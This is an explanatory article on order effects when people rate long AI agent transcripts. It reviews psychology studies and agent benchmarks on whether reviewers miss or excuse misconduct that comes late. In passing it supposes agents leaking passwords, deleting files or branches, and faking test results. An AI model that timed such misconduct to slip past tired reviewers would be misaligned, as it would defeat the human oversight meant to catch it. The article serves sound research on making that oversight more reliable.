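# Order effects when people rate long AI agent transcripts

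## What is an order effect in the rating of an agent transcript?

An order effect is a change in a person's judgment that comes only from the order in which they read the same material. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task largely by itself, running commands, editing files, searching the web, reading the results and choosing its next action. The software around the model records these steps in a transcript, which people read to judge how the agent behaved. There is an order effect if, for example, a reviewer would fail an agent for leaking a customer's password on the second page of the transcript but pass it for the same leak on the ninetieth page, with everything else equal.

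The particular worry with long transcripts is that after many pages of competent work, a reviewer will miss or excuse misconduct near the end. This is a hypothesis, because psychologists have found order effects in both directions, and in much of the most closely related evidence the end of a sequence influences judgments more than the beginning. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would place the same act of misconduct at different points in an agent's transcript and compare people's judgments.

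### What reviewers read, and how much of it

A transcript is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results during one task. A tool call is a request to run an outside program, such as a search engine or a command line. Many papers call a transcript a trajectory or a trace. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" more widely, for any record a system generates, including timestamps, token counts and scores. One entry in a transcript is a step, or a turn if the transcript is a conversation. A segment is a run of consecutive steps that someone sees or rates as a unit. The reviewer is the person who reads the transcript to judge it, and the overall rating is the single score or verdict they give the whole transcript.

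A test can check whether an agent finished the job, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a correct result can hide harmful steps and that two failures can differ enormously. For example, a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a coding agent that fails on a syntax error from one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code's history. So safety reviewers read transcripts to find violations, and evaluators read them to score the quality of the work. Developers also use human verdicts as training labels. They may train a second model to predict the verdicts and then reward the agent based on those predictions. If the human raters tended to excuse late misconduct, the agent's rewards would then carry the same bias.

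Language models now do much of the judging, and researchers check them against human verdicts, so errors in those verdicts can also distort the checks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, tested its automatic judge against the majority vote of three annotators on 200 transcripts. If the annotators give too much weight to the early steps, a judge with the same bias will look accurate.

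The tasks behind the transcripts have quickly become longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than the exact hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time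 changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon of 27 hours describes how difficult a task is, not how long the transcript takes to read or how long the agent took to produce it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Step counts are a better guide to how much there is to read, and they vary widely. In Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs, the median is 10 steps for algorithm-generated runs and 32.5 for hand-crafted ones, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues put the general range at a handful of calls to thousands of steps. In the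 cybersecurity test that Dubois and colleagues use as their worked example, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

Nobody reads all of that closely. METR launches about 1,000 runs for one evaluation, flags suspicious ones partly by machine and partly by hand, and has several people check the flagged runs. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that handle deliveries and bookings, had annotators label about 1,750 interaction records as safe or unsafe in some 15 hours each, or 45 hours in total. That is half a minute per record if every annotator labelled everything, and a minute and a half if they divided the work. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more of them. This is sensible advice for getting to know a dataset, but a safety reviewer who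 followed it would miss whatever happened in the middle of the partly read transcripts, even if their judgment was unbiased.

### Primacy, recency and anchoring

Primacy is an order effect in which earlier material influences the rating more, and recency is one in which later material does. Memory researchers also use these words for people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. A reviewer may show recency in memory but primacy in judgment, remembering the last ten steps best while still holding an opinion formed during the first ten.

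Anchoring means judging by adjusting from a starting value, usually too little. It can produce primacy if the reviewer forms a rough score early and then adjusts it only slightly. The starting value can also come from something other than the agent's early conduct, such as the task's pass-or-fail result, which logs often include. A reviewer who sees "pass" at the top of the screen has an anchor before reading any of the steps.

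Order effects can also depend on when the reviewer has to answer. The reviewer may give a judgment after each piece of evidence (a step-by-step response) or a single judgment after all of it (an end-of-sequence response). The same person reading the same evidence may show primacy in one mode and recency in the other. Psychologists describe this pattern with the belief-adjustment model, in which each new item shifts a running opinion. Safety annotation mostly uses end-of-sequence responses. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, annotators gave each of 160 complete four-turn transcripts a single label, safe or unsafe.

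The effects above come from order within one transcript. Reviewers also work through a queue, and the transcript they have just rated can influence the next rating, which is called carry-over. A mediocre agent may look good after a disastrous one, or may be rated lower because the reviewer partly blames it for the previous agent's failures. Shuffling the queue separately for each reviewer keeps carry-over from consistently favouring any one agent. Shuffling doesn't remove order effects within a transcript, because every reviewer still reads step 1 before step 2.

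### The overall rating as a weighted sum

A little arithmetic makes these definitions precise. Divide a transcript into n segments and let the reviewer's scores for them be s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Give each segment a weight w, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1. The overall rating is then

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Equal weights give the plain average. The weights fall from the beginning of the transcript to the end under primacy, and rise under recency. The formula describes how far the verdict would move if one segment changed, whether or not reviewers do the sum in their heads.

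Suppose a rating is the weighted average of ten segment scores, nine of which are 9 and one of which is 1. The bad segment scores 8 points lower than the others, so the rating is 9 − 8w, where w is the bad segment's weight. If all the weights are equal, w is 0.1 and the rating is 8.2 regardless of the bad segment's position. Now suppose each segment has 0.8 times the weight of the one before it. If the weights sum to 1, the first segment has a weight of 0.224 and the last has a weight of 0.030. The rating is then about 7.2 if the agent misbehaves in the first segment and about 8.8 if it misbehaves in the last, so with a pass mark of 8 the agent would fail only in the first case.

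| Rule for the overall rating | Bad segment first | Bad segment fifth | Bad segment last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Primacy: each weight 0.8 times the one before | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Recency: each weight 1.25 times the one before | 8.8 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Last segment only | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Worst segment only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor of 0.8 is an illustration, not an estimate of how anyone reads. In the table, primacy raises the rating of late misconduct from 8.2 to 8.8, which is much less than the increase from 1 to 8.2 that comes from averaging at all. The problem is worse in longer transcripts. With twenty segments, one of them bad, the plain average is 8.6, so a reviewer with no order effect would still give a high rating to an agent that did something unforgivable.

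### Missing misconduct and excusing it

A reviewer might give a high rating to a transcript that ends in misconduct for two reasons. In a detection failure, the reviewer doesn't notice the misconduct. In a weighting failure, the reviewer notices it but gives it too little weight. In the formula, a detection failure changes the segment's score from 1 to 9, because the segment looked like all the others, so the overall rating is 9. A weighting failure keeps the score of 1 but reduces its weight, which gives an overall rating of 8.8 in the example. These ratings are too close to reliably show which failure occurred, so a researcher has to ask reviewers what they saw, for instance by having them mark the worst step.

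The formula handles one common kind of excuse badly because it is a simple weighted sum, which treats each score as independent of what came before. Human readers probably do not score that way. A reviewer who has watched an agent behave well for an hour may take its deletion of a folder for an honest mistake and score that segment 5, where a fresh reader would give it 1. This belongs with weighting failures because the reviewer noticed the deletion, even though the score changed rather than the weight.

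Distinguishing the two failures is useful because they need different fixes. Search tools, highlighting and shorter reading sessions may help a reviewer who overlooks things, but they will not help one who saw the deletion and did not think it mattered.

### Which rule fits which question

Whether the plain average is the right standard depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A reviewer judging the quality of a piece of work may reasonably average over segments or consider only the final outcome, since a user who asked for working code may not care that the agent's first two attempts crashed. For safety, one grave violation can make the whole transcript unsafe, however good the rest was. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers through long plans, counts a transcript as safe only if every planning and tool-use step meets the safety criterion. Kirgis and colleagues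 argue that a safety analysis may need only a small number of confirmed incidents, so the search should above all avoid missing any.

A reviewer who actually scores a transcript by its worst step doesn't weight the steps, so a step's position can affect the score only by changing whether the reviewer notices it and how severely they score it. This is a strong argument for asking about safety separately from quality, as *AgentBoundary* (2026) does by scoring helpfulness and the risk of the agent's tool calls separately. When several annotators in that study scored the same episodes, they gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for risk and 49.6% for helpfulness. Some of that gap may come from the episodes themselves, since it is easy to agree on risk if most episodes carry none.

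High agreement between raters does not rule out an order effect. The two annotators for *LPS-Bench* agreed on 210 of 216 transcripts, but they read the same steps in the same order, so an order effect they shared would not show up as disagreement. Some researchers try to prevent order effects through instructions. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of spoken dialogues, tells its raters to consider all turns and not only the last. This guards against giving late turns too much weight, whereas the worry with long agent transcripts is that early steps get too much weight.

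### When order carries information

In a classic order experiment, a person reads a list of adjectives or a set of separate arguments, which the experimenter can shuffle without changing what they mean. The steps of a transcript can't be shuffled this way because, as Kirgis and colleagues describe, the results and error messages from each step feed into the next. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried.

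Some differences in judgment that result from order are therefore correct. An agent that deletes a directory and then asks the user for permission has done something wrong, even though asking first would have been fine. A mistake that the agent repairs and reports twenty steps later should count for less than the same mistake made in the last step and never repaired. Early steps can also be good evidence about later ones. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's intentions often appear in its written reasoning before any action reflects them. If the agent wrote at step 12 that it could fake the test results, the reviewer has good reason to be suspicious of an odd-looking file at step 80.

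By the same reasoning, raters can fairly treat good early conduct as a reason to favour an innocent explanation of an ambiguous late act. But eighty careful steps don't make a clear violation safe, such as sending a password to a stranger. An experimenter who wants to call a difference in verdicts an error therefore has to use a clear violation and place it where the surrounding steps neither authorise nor undo it.

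## Why can early information outweigh later information?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for primacy. Readers may interpret later information differently because of what came before, pay less attention to it, or understand it properly but adjust their earlier opinion too little. More than one of these can happen at once. Experimenters have separated some of these effects, but mostly with lists of adjectives, short runs of numbers and product descriptions, all of which are shorter than a long transcript.

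### Early items change the meaning of later ones

In the classic experiment, reported in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the social psychologist Solomon Asch read two groups six adjectives describing an imaginary person. One group, of 34 people, heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and the other, of 24, heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a problem person whose difficulties held back their abilities. Asch then read both orders to a new group of 24, starting with the one that begins with "envious", and 14 of them said the second reading changed their impression. Some of the other ten said they had waited for the whole list before deciding, so people can delay judgment, at least for the few seconds it takes to hear six words.

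Asch's explanation was that listeners form an impression from the first words and interpret later words to fit it. For example, "impulsive" can sound energetic in someone intelligent and alarming in someone envious. In a separate experiment, he asked people for synonyms of "strong", the last word in two lists. When the list opened with "kind, wise, honest", people offered words like "fearless" and "helpful", and when it opened with "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous", they offered "ruthless" and "overbearing". This shows that context affects how people understand a word, but not that earlier context affects it more than later context, because he changed the opening words and kept the order fixed.

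Another of Asch's lists more closely resembles a transcript with late misconduct, because it gave six respectable traits, from "intelligent" to "cautious", and ended with "evasive". This order still tended to produce a better impression than the reverse, but less clearly than in the main experiment, because listeners treated "evasive" in opposite ways. Some played it down or ignored it. Others revised their whole impression because of it, and one began to think of the person as "somewhat sneaky or sly". If reviewers split like this over an agent's late misconduct, few of their ratings would be close to the average.

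Asch also found that people overlook contradictions when they take the material as describing one person. He told 52 people that the first three adjectives of the original list described one person and the last three another, then later revealed that all six described the same person. Of these people, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. In a comparison group of 24 who heard all six words as one description, nine reported difficulty, and only two of those nine mentioned a contradiction.

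More recent evidence suggests that the order effect is small. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, used descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious" to test whether primacy arises because listeners expect speakers to put important things first. According to FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, she found a small primacy effect and no evidence for this explanation. The explanation would fit transcripts poorly anyway, because their steps appear in the order they happened rather than in an order someone chose.

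Judgments of wrongdoing can depend on order too. In the first study by Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023), with 132 US participants, mitigating facts about a wrongdoer's background reduced the punishment people chose only if they read those facts before the violation. A change of meaning would explain this, since people who already know the background can use it to interpret the act. Alternatively, readers who saw the violation first may have formed a bad opinion of the wrongdoer and stuck to it.

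### Attention falls along the series

Norman Anderson, a psychologist who modelled impressions as weighted averages, developed a simpler explanation in the 1960s. He proposed that the late words keep their meaning but get less weight because people attend to them less. In the formula for the overall rating, less attention lowers the weight w of a late segment, whereas a change of meaning alters its score s.

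Researchers can test this with numbers, because 150 means the same thing wherever it appears. Hendrick and Costantini (1970), in *Number averaging behavior*, read sets of six numbers to 17 students, one number every two seconds, and asked them to guess each set's average. Every set had three high numbers, three low ones and a true average of 95.8. The mean guess was 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low ones did. The high numbers averaged about 165 and the low ones about 26, so the 16.6 gap between the two orders means the first three numbers carried roughly 56% of the weight. In a second experiment, the gap was 14.0 for sets whose high and low numbers were far apart and 8.2 for sets where they were closer together, which is what unequal weights would produce.

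So primacy doesn't require a change of meaning. The result is still compatible with anchoring, since a student could have started from the first number and adjusted too little. Better evidence for attention comes from earlier experiments that Hendrick and Costantini review, some of them Anderson's. People who had to pronounce each adjective aloud or recall the list showed recency instead of primacy. Saying "envious" aloud forces the listener to attend to it, but shouldn't stop "intelligent" from changing its meaning. However, attention loss can't be the whole explanation, because equal attention to every word should have removed the order effect, and instead the later words counted for more.

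In another test of attention, Yates and Curley (*Contingency judgment*, 1986) asked people to judge whether two yes-or-no variables were related when they weren't. Early cases influenced the judgments more than later ones. The researchers warned only some participants that they would have to recall how often each combination had occurred. From the effect of this warning, they concluded that attention had declined over the series.

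### The reader adjusts too little from an anchor

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed anchoring to people adjusting too little from an initial value. In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) report an emerging consensus that the anchor instead brings to mind facts that agree with it. On this view, a reviewer who sees "pass" at the top of a transcript might remember the agent's good steps more easily.

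*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) tested whether an anchor's position matters. In the study, 289 people estimated eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi and the top speed of a penguin. Each question came with background information and an anchor that was clearly too high or too low. One group saw the anchor before the background, and the other saw it afterwards. The researchers divided each estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull. The average was 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with it last, so the anchor had a stronger pull when it came first. Recency would have produced the opposite result, since an anchor shown last is freshest in memory.

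In a second study, 175 people made estimates while remembering either a two-digit or a six-digit number. The early anchor's advantage was larger with the six-digit number. It was also larger among people with less working memory, at 0.61 standard deviations in the lowest-scoring third and 0.24 in the highest. Long transcripts might strengthen anchoring in the same way, because reviewers have to keep track of file names, instructions and earlier errors. This is a guess, since the study used memorized digits and estimates about penguins rather than transcripts.

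The direction of the first result is clear, but its size is in doubt. Wu and colleagues report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their own means and standard deviations give about 0.8. The prediction was also loose. The part of their formula that comes from language models is only about 0.05, and they multiply it by a constant calibrated on older anchoring research. That constant has to be between about 7 and 11 to reach the predicted range. They preregistered both studies but provide the preregistrations only on request.

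The same paper presents a theorem that primacy is unavoidable in language models that read from left to right. In such a model, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can influence everything after it. Each token assigns weights, called attention, to the tokens it draws on, and these weights add up to 1. If every token in a 100-token text spread its attention evenly, the first token would receive a total of 5.19 in each layer of the model and the last would receive 0.01.

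The proof fails when attention is not spread evenly. In a text of three tokens, the first can attend only to itself. Suppose the second gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to the first, and the third gives 0.9 to the second and 0.05 each to the first and itself. The first token then receives 1.15 in total and the second receives 1.8, although the proof requires the total to fall from each token to the next. Wu and colleagues also define primacy as any change in the output when the input is reversed, so a model that favoured the end of a text would also count as showing primacy. At most the theorem shows that order matters, which is close to its starting assumption that the output depends on position. It is even weaker evidence about human reviewers, who can scroll back to an early step after reading a late one.

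### The reader bends new evidence toward a current favourite

People may also rate new evidence as more favourable than it is because they already like the option, or less favourable because they don't. Bond and colleagues call this information distortion. They asked 118 students to imagine deciding whether to buy a personal digital assistant, a handheld organiser, with a $150 gift. The students read six descriptions, one to a page. Four were neutral, one described useful software, and one gave a price of about $199. The researchers put either the software or the price description first and the other fifth.

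The students rated the neutral descriptions an average of 6.06 on a nine-point scale when the software came first, and 4.86 when the price came first. They rated the price, which was about $50 over budget, 4.06 when it came first and 5.02 when it came fifth, almost exactly the middle of the scale. On average, then, students who started with good news did not see the price as a drawback. In the end, 48% of them chose to buy, compared with 22% of those who saw the price first.

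Falling attention can't easily explain this, because the students rated each description as soon as they had read it. They also said after every page which way they were leaning and how confident they were. Frequent responses are often associated with recency, as in the adjective studies, but here the early information had more influence. Asking reviewers for ratings along the way may therefore not prevent this effect if each rating also reminds them which side they are on.

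In a second experiment, 54 students evaluated scholarship candidates using six pieces of information. Those asked to award or deny the scholarship rated the later pieces at 6.42 if they leaned toward the candidate after the first piece, and at 5.10 if they leaned against. This is weaker evidence because Bond and colleagues didn't control which way students first leaned, and a generous rater would score both the first piece and the later ones highly. The first experiment avoids this problem by controlling what people read first. A third experiment found distortion in how people judged the odds and prize of a lottery, so the effect doesn't depend on vague wording.

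Distortion should be strongest for ambiguous acts, such as an edit to a test file that may have been faulty. However, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) point out in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that the wish for a consistent story could produce either primacy or recency in legal judgments. Similarly, a reviewer who finds forged results at step 300 may reconsider the impressive results at step 40 and stop believing those too.

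### Impressions formed while reading or rebuilt from memory

Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park (1986) distinguished judgments that people form as information arrives from judgments they construct later from memory. According to Bond and colleagues, Hastie and Park's argument was that the first kind should show primacy and the second recency. Safety reviewers know from the start that they must give a verdict, so they probably form an opinion as they read. An engineer who read a transcript to find a bug, and only later has to say whether the agent behaved safely, must rely more on memory and may recall the last steps most easily.

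People also don't always give the most weight to what they remember best. *Affect and Memory*, a study of personality impressions and recall, cites several experiments in which early information influenced people's impressions more, even though they recalled later information better. A rater who remembers a late violation well may therefore still give it too little weight.

Philip Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) tested whether the bias arises while people read the evidence or afterwards. Participants read evidence from a criminal case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first, and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Those who didn't expect to justify their judgment gave more weight to the evidence they read first. People told before reading that they would have to justify it didn't show this bias, but people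 told only after reading did. Both of these groups had the same reason to be careful when they answered, so being told beforehand must have changed how people took in the evidence.

A lab might reduce primacy effects with little effort by telling reviewers, before they open a transcript, that a colleague will ask them to defend their verdict. Adding a box for reasons at the end, with no warning, would resemble the condition in Tetlock's study in which primacy persisted. However, Tetlock's participants had only one short case to consider, and expecting a later discussion may not keep a reviewer attentive through their fiftieth transcript of the day.

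### From short lists to hundreds of steps

The explanations make different predictions about late misconduct, especially if the agent behaved badly from the beginning.

| Explanation | Misconduct at the end of a good transcript | Misconduct at the end of a bad transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Change of meaning | Looks more innocent | Looks more sinister |
| Falling attention | Easy to miss | Easy to miss |
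| Anchoring | Lowers a high early score too little | Adds little to a score that is already low |
| Distortion | Gets too kind a score | Gets too harsh a score |
| Judgment from memory | Stands out | Stands out |

A researcher could test whether reviewers lose attention or interpret or weigh later evidence differently by varying an agent's early conduct while keeping its late misconduct the same. If attention declines over the transcript regardless of how it starts, reviewers should miss the misconduct about equally often after a good start and a bad one. If they always notice it but judge it more leniently after a good start, that would suggest a difference in interpretation or weighting. However, a bad start might also make reviewers suspicious and keep them attentive for longer, which would complicate the comparison.

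The size of the effect is much harder to predict than its direction. The 56-to-44 split in the number experiment would arise if each number counted about 8% less than the one before. With the same decline per segment, the ten-segment example from the previous section would give a rating of about 8.5 when the misconduct comes last, compared with 8.2 for the plain average. But the same decline over a 200-step transcript would give the last step about a ten-millionth of the weight of the first, which is implausibly little. The second half of any text may keep about 44% of the weight, or the decline may level off after a few items, but an experiment with only six numbers can't distinguish these possibilities.

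Unlike transcript reviewers, Asch's listeners couldn't search or reread their short list of adjectives or check one against another, and no single adjective amounted to a serious violation. Experiments with longer descriptions suggest that content can matter more than position. In *Content and Order in the Formation of Impressions*, which used sections of stories about fictional characters, some sections dominated the final judgment wherever they appeared. Primacy emerged only when no section dominated and readers gave a single rating at the end. A flagrant violation in a transcript may likewise dominate a reviewer's rating wherever it appears.

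*Valence and position of inconsistent information in impression formation* (1981) describes an experiment similar to the missing test on transcripts. Students rated a person's character from a description that was entirely favourable or entirely unfavourable except for one contrary statement at the beginning, middle or end. The statement's position had no significant effect, although the ratings consistently leaned toward primacy. Negative information influenced four of the six final ratings more than positive information did. The position of a single bad act may still matter, but any effect was too small for this study to establish.

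Judgments of real behaviour provide the strongest evidence against a general primacy effect. For *There Is No Primacy Effect in Interpersonal Perception*, Wiedenroth, Wessels and Leising (2020) had 1,395 people judge videos of 200 others in ten situations, and found no such effect in a series of preregistered analyses. Agent transcripts differ from videos of people, but both show actual behaviour, whereas a list of adjectives gives the reader someone else's conclusions.

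## When does the end outweigh the beginning?

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (*Cognitive Psychology*, 1992) is the best-known attempt to predict when primacy or recency will occur. In the model, order matters because the size of each shift in a person's opinion depends on the opinion they already hold.

### How the model works

Let S be a reader's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an agent behaved well. After item k, the belief is

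Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before the item, s(xₖ) is how good or bad the item seems, and R is the reference point the reader compares it with. For evidence that counts for or against a claim, s runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. The weight wₖ belongs to a single adjustment, unlike the weights in the earlier formula for the overall rating, and it depends on the direction of the news:

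- for bad news, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁
- for good news, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁)

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the reader's sensitivities to bad and good items. The better the reader's current opinion, the more a bad item lowers it and the less a good item can raise it. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues call the current opinion the anchor and say that the same disconfirming item has a greater impact when the anchor is larger.

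Suppose the belief starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 0.5, and the reader reads one good item (+0.6) and one equally bad item (−0.6). If the good item comes first, its weight is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the belief rises by 0.15 to 0.65. The bad item then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 and lowers the belief by 0.195, to 0.455. In the reverse order, the belief first falls to 0.35 and then rises by 0.195 to 0.545. In both orders, the reader's final opinion of the agent leans slightly towards the item read last.

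The gap between the two orders, 0.09 here, equals αβ multiplied by the strengths of the two items, whatever the starting belief, so recency should grow as the conflicting items get stronger. Order doesn't matter if both items are good, because each one removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. It also doesn't matter if both are bad, because each one removes a fixed share of the belief.

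*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) simplifies the model by omitting α and β. The published version of the paper also describes a variant in which R is the minimum strength the reader will accept. In this variant, a weak argument in someone's favour can count against them. Similarly, a reviewer who expects a solid reason for a deleted file might think worse of an agent that gives a weak one.

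### One final answer, complex evidence and long series

The equation describes someone who adjusts after every item. A person who answers only once, at the end, may anchor on the start of the series and adjust once for their combined impression of the rest. The later items then share one adjustment, which favours primacy.

In complex tasks, which involve a lot of information or unfamiliar material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even when people are asked for only one judgment at the end. They didn't expect this in simple tasks. Their reasoning, as Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, is that keeping everything in mind until the end demands too much memory, so people update as they go even if nobody asks them to. For long series, the usual reading of the model is that people tire and become less sensitive to new information, which shifts judgments toward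 primacy.

| Mixed evidence | Answer after each item | One answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull toward primacy | Pull toward primacy |

The bottom row matters most for transcripts and is also the least definite. Late items have less effect as the reader tires, but a late bad item still has more effect if the reader's opinion was good until then. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the reader's sensitivity falls. The next table shows this for ten segments, nine good and one bad, using the numbers from the example. In the last column, the reader anchors on the first segment and then adjusts once for the plain average of the other nine.

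| Position of the bad segment | Adjusts after each segment | Same, but sensitivity falls 20% each time | One adjustment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Fifth | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Last | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

With these numbers, recency turns into primacy once sensitivity falls by more than about 15% per segment. Nobody knows the true figure for people reading transcripts. Recency also leads a reviewer of this kind to forgive early misconduct, though they would catch it late in the transcript. In the first column, the reviewer's belief still ends at 0.97 when an agent leaks a password in the first segment and then works properly.

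A long agent transcript is also complex, and the model's assumptions about length and complexity lead to opposite predictions. It is also unclear how many items such a transcript contains. Three hundred steps are a long series if the reviewer weighs each one, but a short series if the reviewer thinks of them as four or five phases of work.

### Experiments on jurors, auditors and job candidates

The prediction that people who respond step by step will favor later evidence has held up well. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, 723 participants judged whether five sticks were longer or shorter than 5 inches on average. Two contestants, who each stood to earn money for one of the two verdicts, tried to persuade them by revealing one stick each. The participants gave an opinion after each stick. When the two sticks were equally strong evidence for opposite verdicts, an even-handed judge would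 have been undecided, but the participants leaned toward the verdict that the second stick supported.

Qiao and Lagnado compared the two response modes using a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, whose conviction for killing her two baby sons was overturned on appeal. The 159 participants read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some read the prosecution evidence first, and the rest read the defence evidence first. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every item, and the other after each set of four. In the first group, the average final estimate was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. In the second group, order made no significant difference, although the model predicts recency there too for a case this complex.

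In a second study, 93 people judged the first four items one at a time and the last four as a block. Their final estimates averaged 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, not a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency came from judging the latest evidence one item at a time. That is plausible, but the margin of error on the 5.3-point difference is nearly 10 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate recency effect. The "end-of-sequence" group in the first study also had to state an opinion halfway through, so neither study tested people who read everything and then answered once, as most safety reviewers do.

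For the people who judged every item, Qiao and Lagnado also calculated what each new estimate should have been under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. They based this on the person's previous estimate and own view of the new item's strength. The actual estimates were generally close to the calculated ones. But Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in any order if each item's strength stays the same. The order effect therefore most likely arose because items seemed stronger or weaker depending on when people read them, though small errors at each step could also have added up.

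Auditors have shown recency even when they answered only at the end. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, gave detailed audit cases to 251 experienced auditors across four experiments. When the evidence was all favourable or all unfavourable, order had no significant effect, as the algebra predicts. With two conflicting items, recency appeared only when auditors responded step by step, but with four it also appeared when they responded only at the end. The two extra items apparently made the task demanding enough for auditors to update their beliefs as they read.

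*Order Effects in Personnel Decision-Making* (Highhouse and Gallo, 1997) is probably the experiment closest to rating an agent, because its participants judged behaviour. After training as raters, 117 university students watched a job candidate do two role-play exercises, one well and one badly. The ratings showed a recency effect whether the students rated each exercise or only the whole performance. They also showed contrast, meaning that one exercise looked better or worse because of the other. However, two exercises are too few to tire a rater, so the study doesn't show what would happen over fifty.

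Differences in the material may explain why these results conflict with Qiao and Lagnado's. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a criminal case as a whole fit the evidence into a story, an idea they take from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on jurors. A reader working out what caused what has less reason to care which fact they read first. An agent's steps form a story more easily than separate audit findings do, since each step responds to the results of the last, so a reviewer who tries to reconstruct events might show little order effect.

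Other mock jurors did show recency. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak items of evidence, and gave more guilty verdicts when the last item was strong than when it was weak. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* describes another mock trial, in which 32% of jurors convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and the exonerating evidence last, compared with 40% when the order was balanced. The researchers had expected primacy to be stronger among jurors who formed an early leaning, but found no support for this. Bond and colleagues' shoppers also stated their leanings but showed primacy, so stating an interim opinion evidently doesn't by itself determine the direction of the order effect.

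Training may not reduce recency much. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, taught participants to understand the task and assess the evidence, and still found recency. The effect was larger when the two items differed more in value, as the model predicts. But this was also true when both items supported the same conclusion, where the model predicts no order effect.

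A running average would produce that pattern. If each new item pulls the opinion a fixed fraction of the way toward its own value, then swapping the order of an excellent item and a decent one changes the result. A dull but harmless final stretch could therefore lower the rating of an otherwise excellent agent transcript. One rival to the belief-adjustment model borrows its mathematics from quantum physics. According to *An ACT-R Model of Order Effects*, it accounted for sequential belief updating better than several competitors.

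### Contrast and neglect of earlier beliefs

The belief-adjustment model explains recency by contrast, meaning that bad news has more effect on a good opinion than on a poor one. In *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026) found contrast, although they had predicted that people would cling to their existing impressions. Each day for six days in their first study, 86 people in the UK with management experience received four facts about an invented employee and four about a holiday house, and rated both. In one condition, the news about the employee went from mostly bad to entirely good, while the news about the house changed in the opposite direction. The other condition reversed this.

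After three days, everyone had read six good and six bad facts about both an employee and a house, and their ratings contradicted Li and colleagues' prediction. In both studies, facts that clashed with a person's current impression changed it more than they would have changed an unbiased reader's, and the effect was stronger for bad facts. Li and colleagues developed the contrast model only after seeing that their prediction had failed, so the first study supports it less strongly than its preregistration might suggest. They found no evidence that people updated differently for the employee and the house. This makes it a little more likely that the result would extend to AI agents, which readers may see as something between a person and an object.

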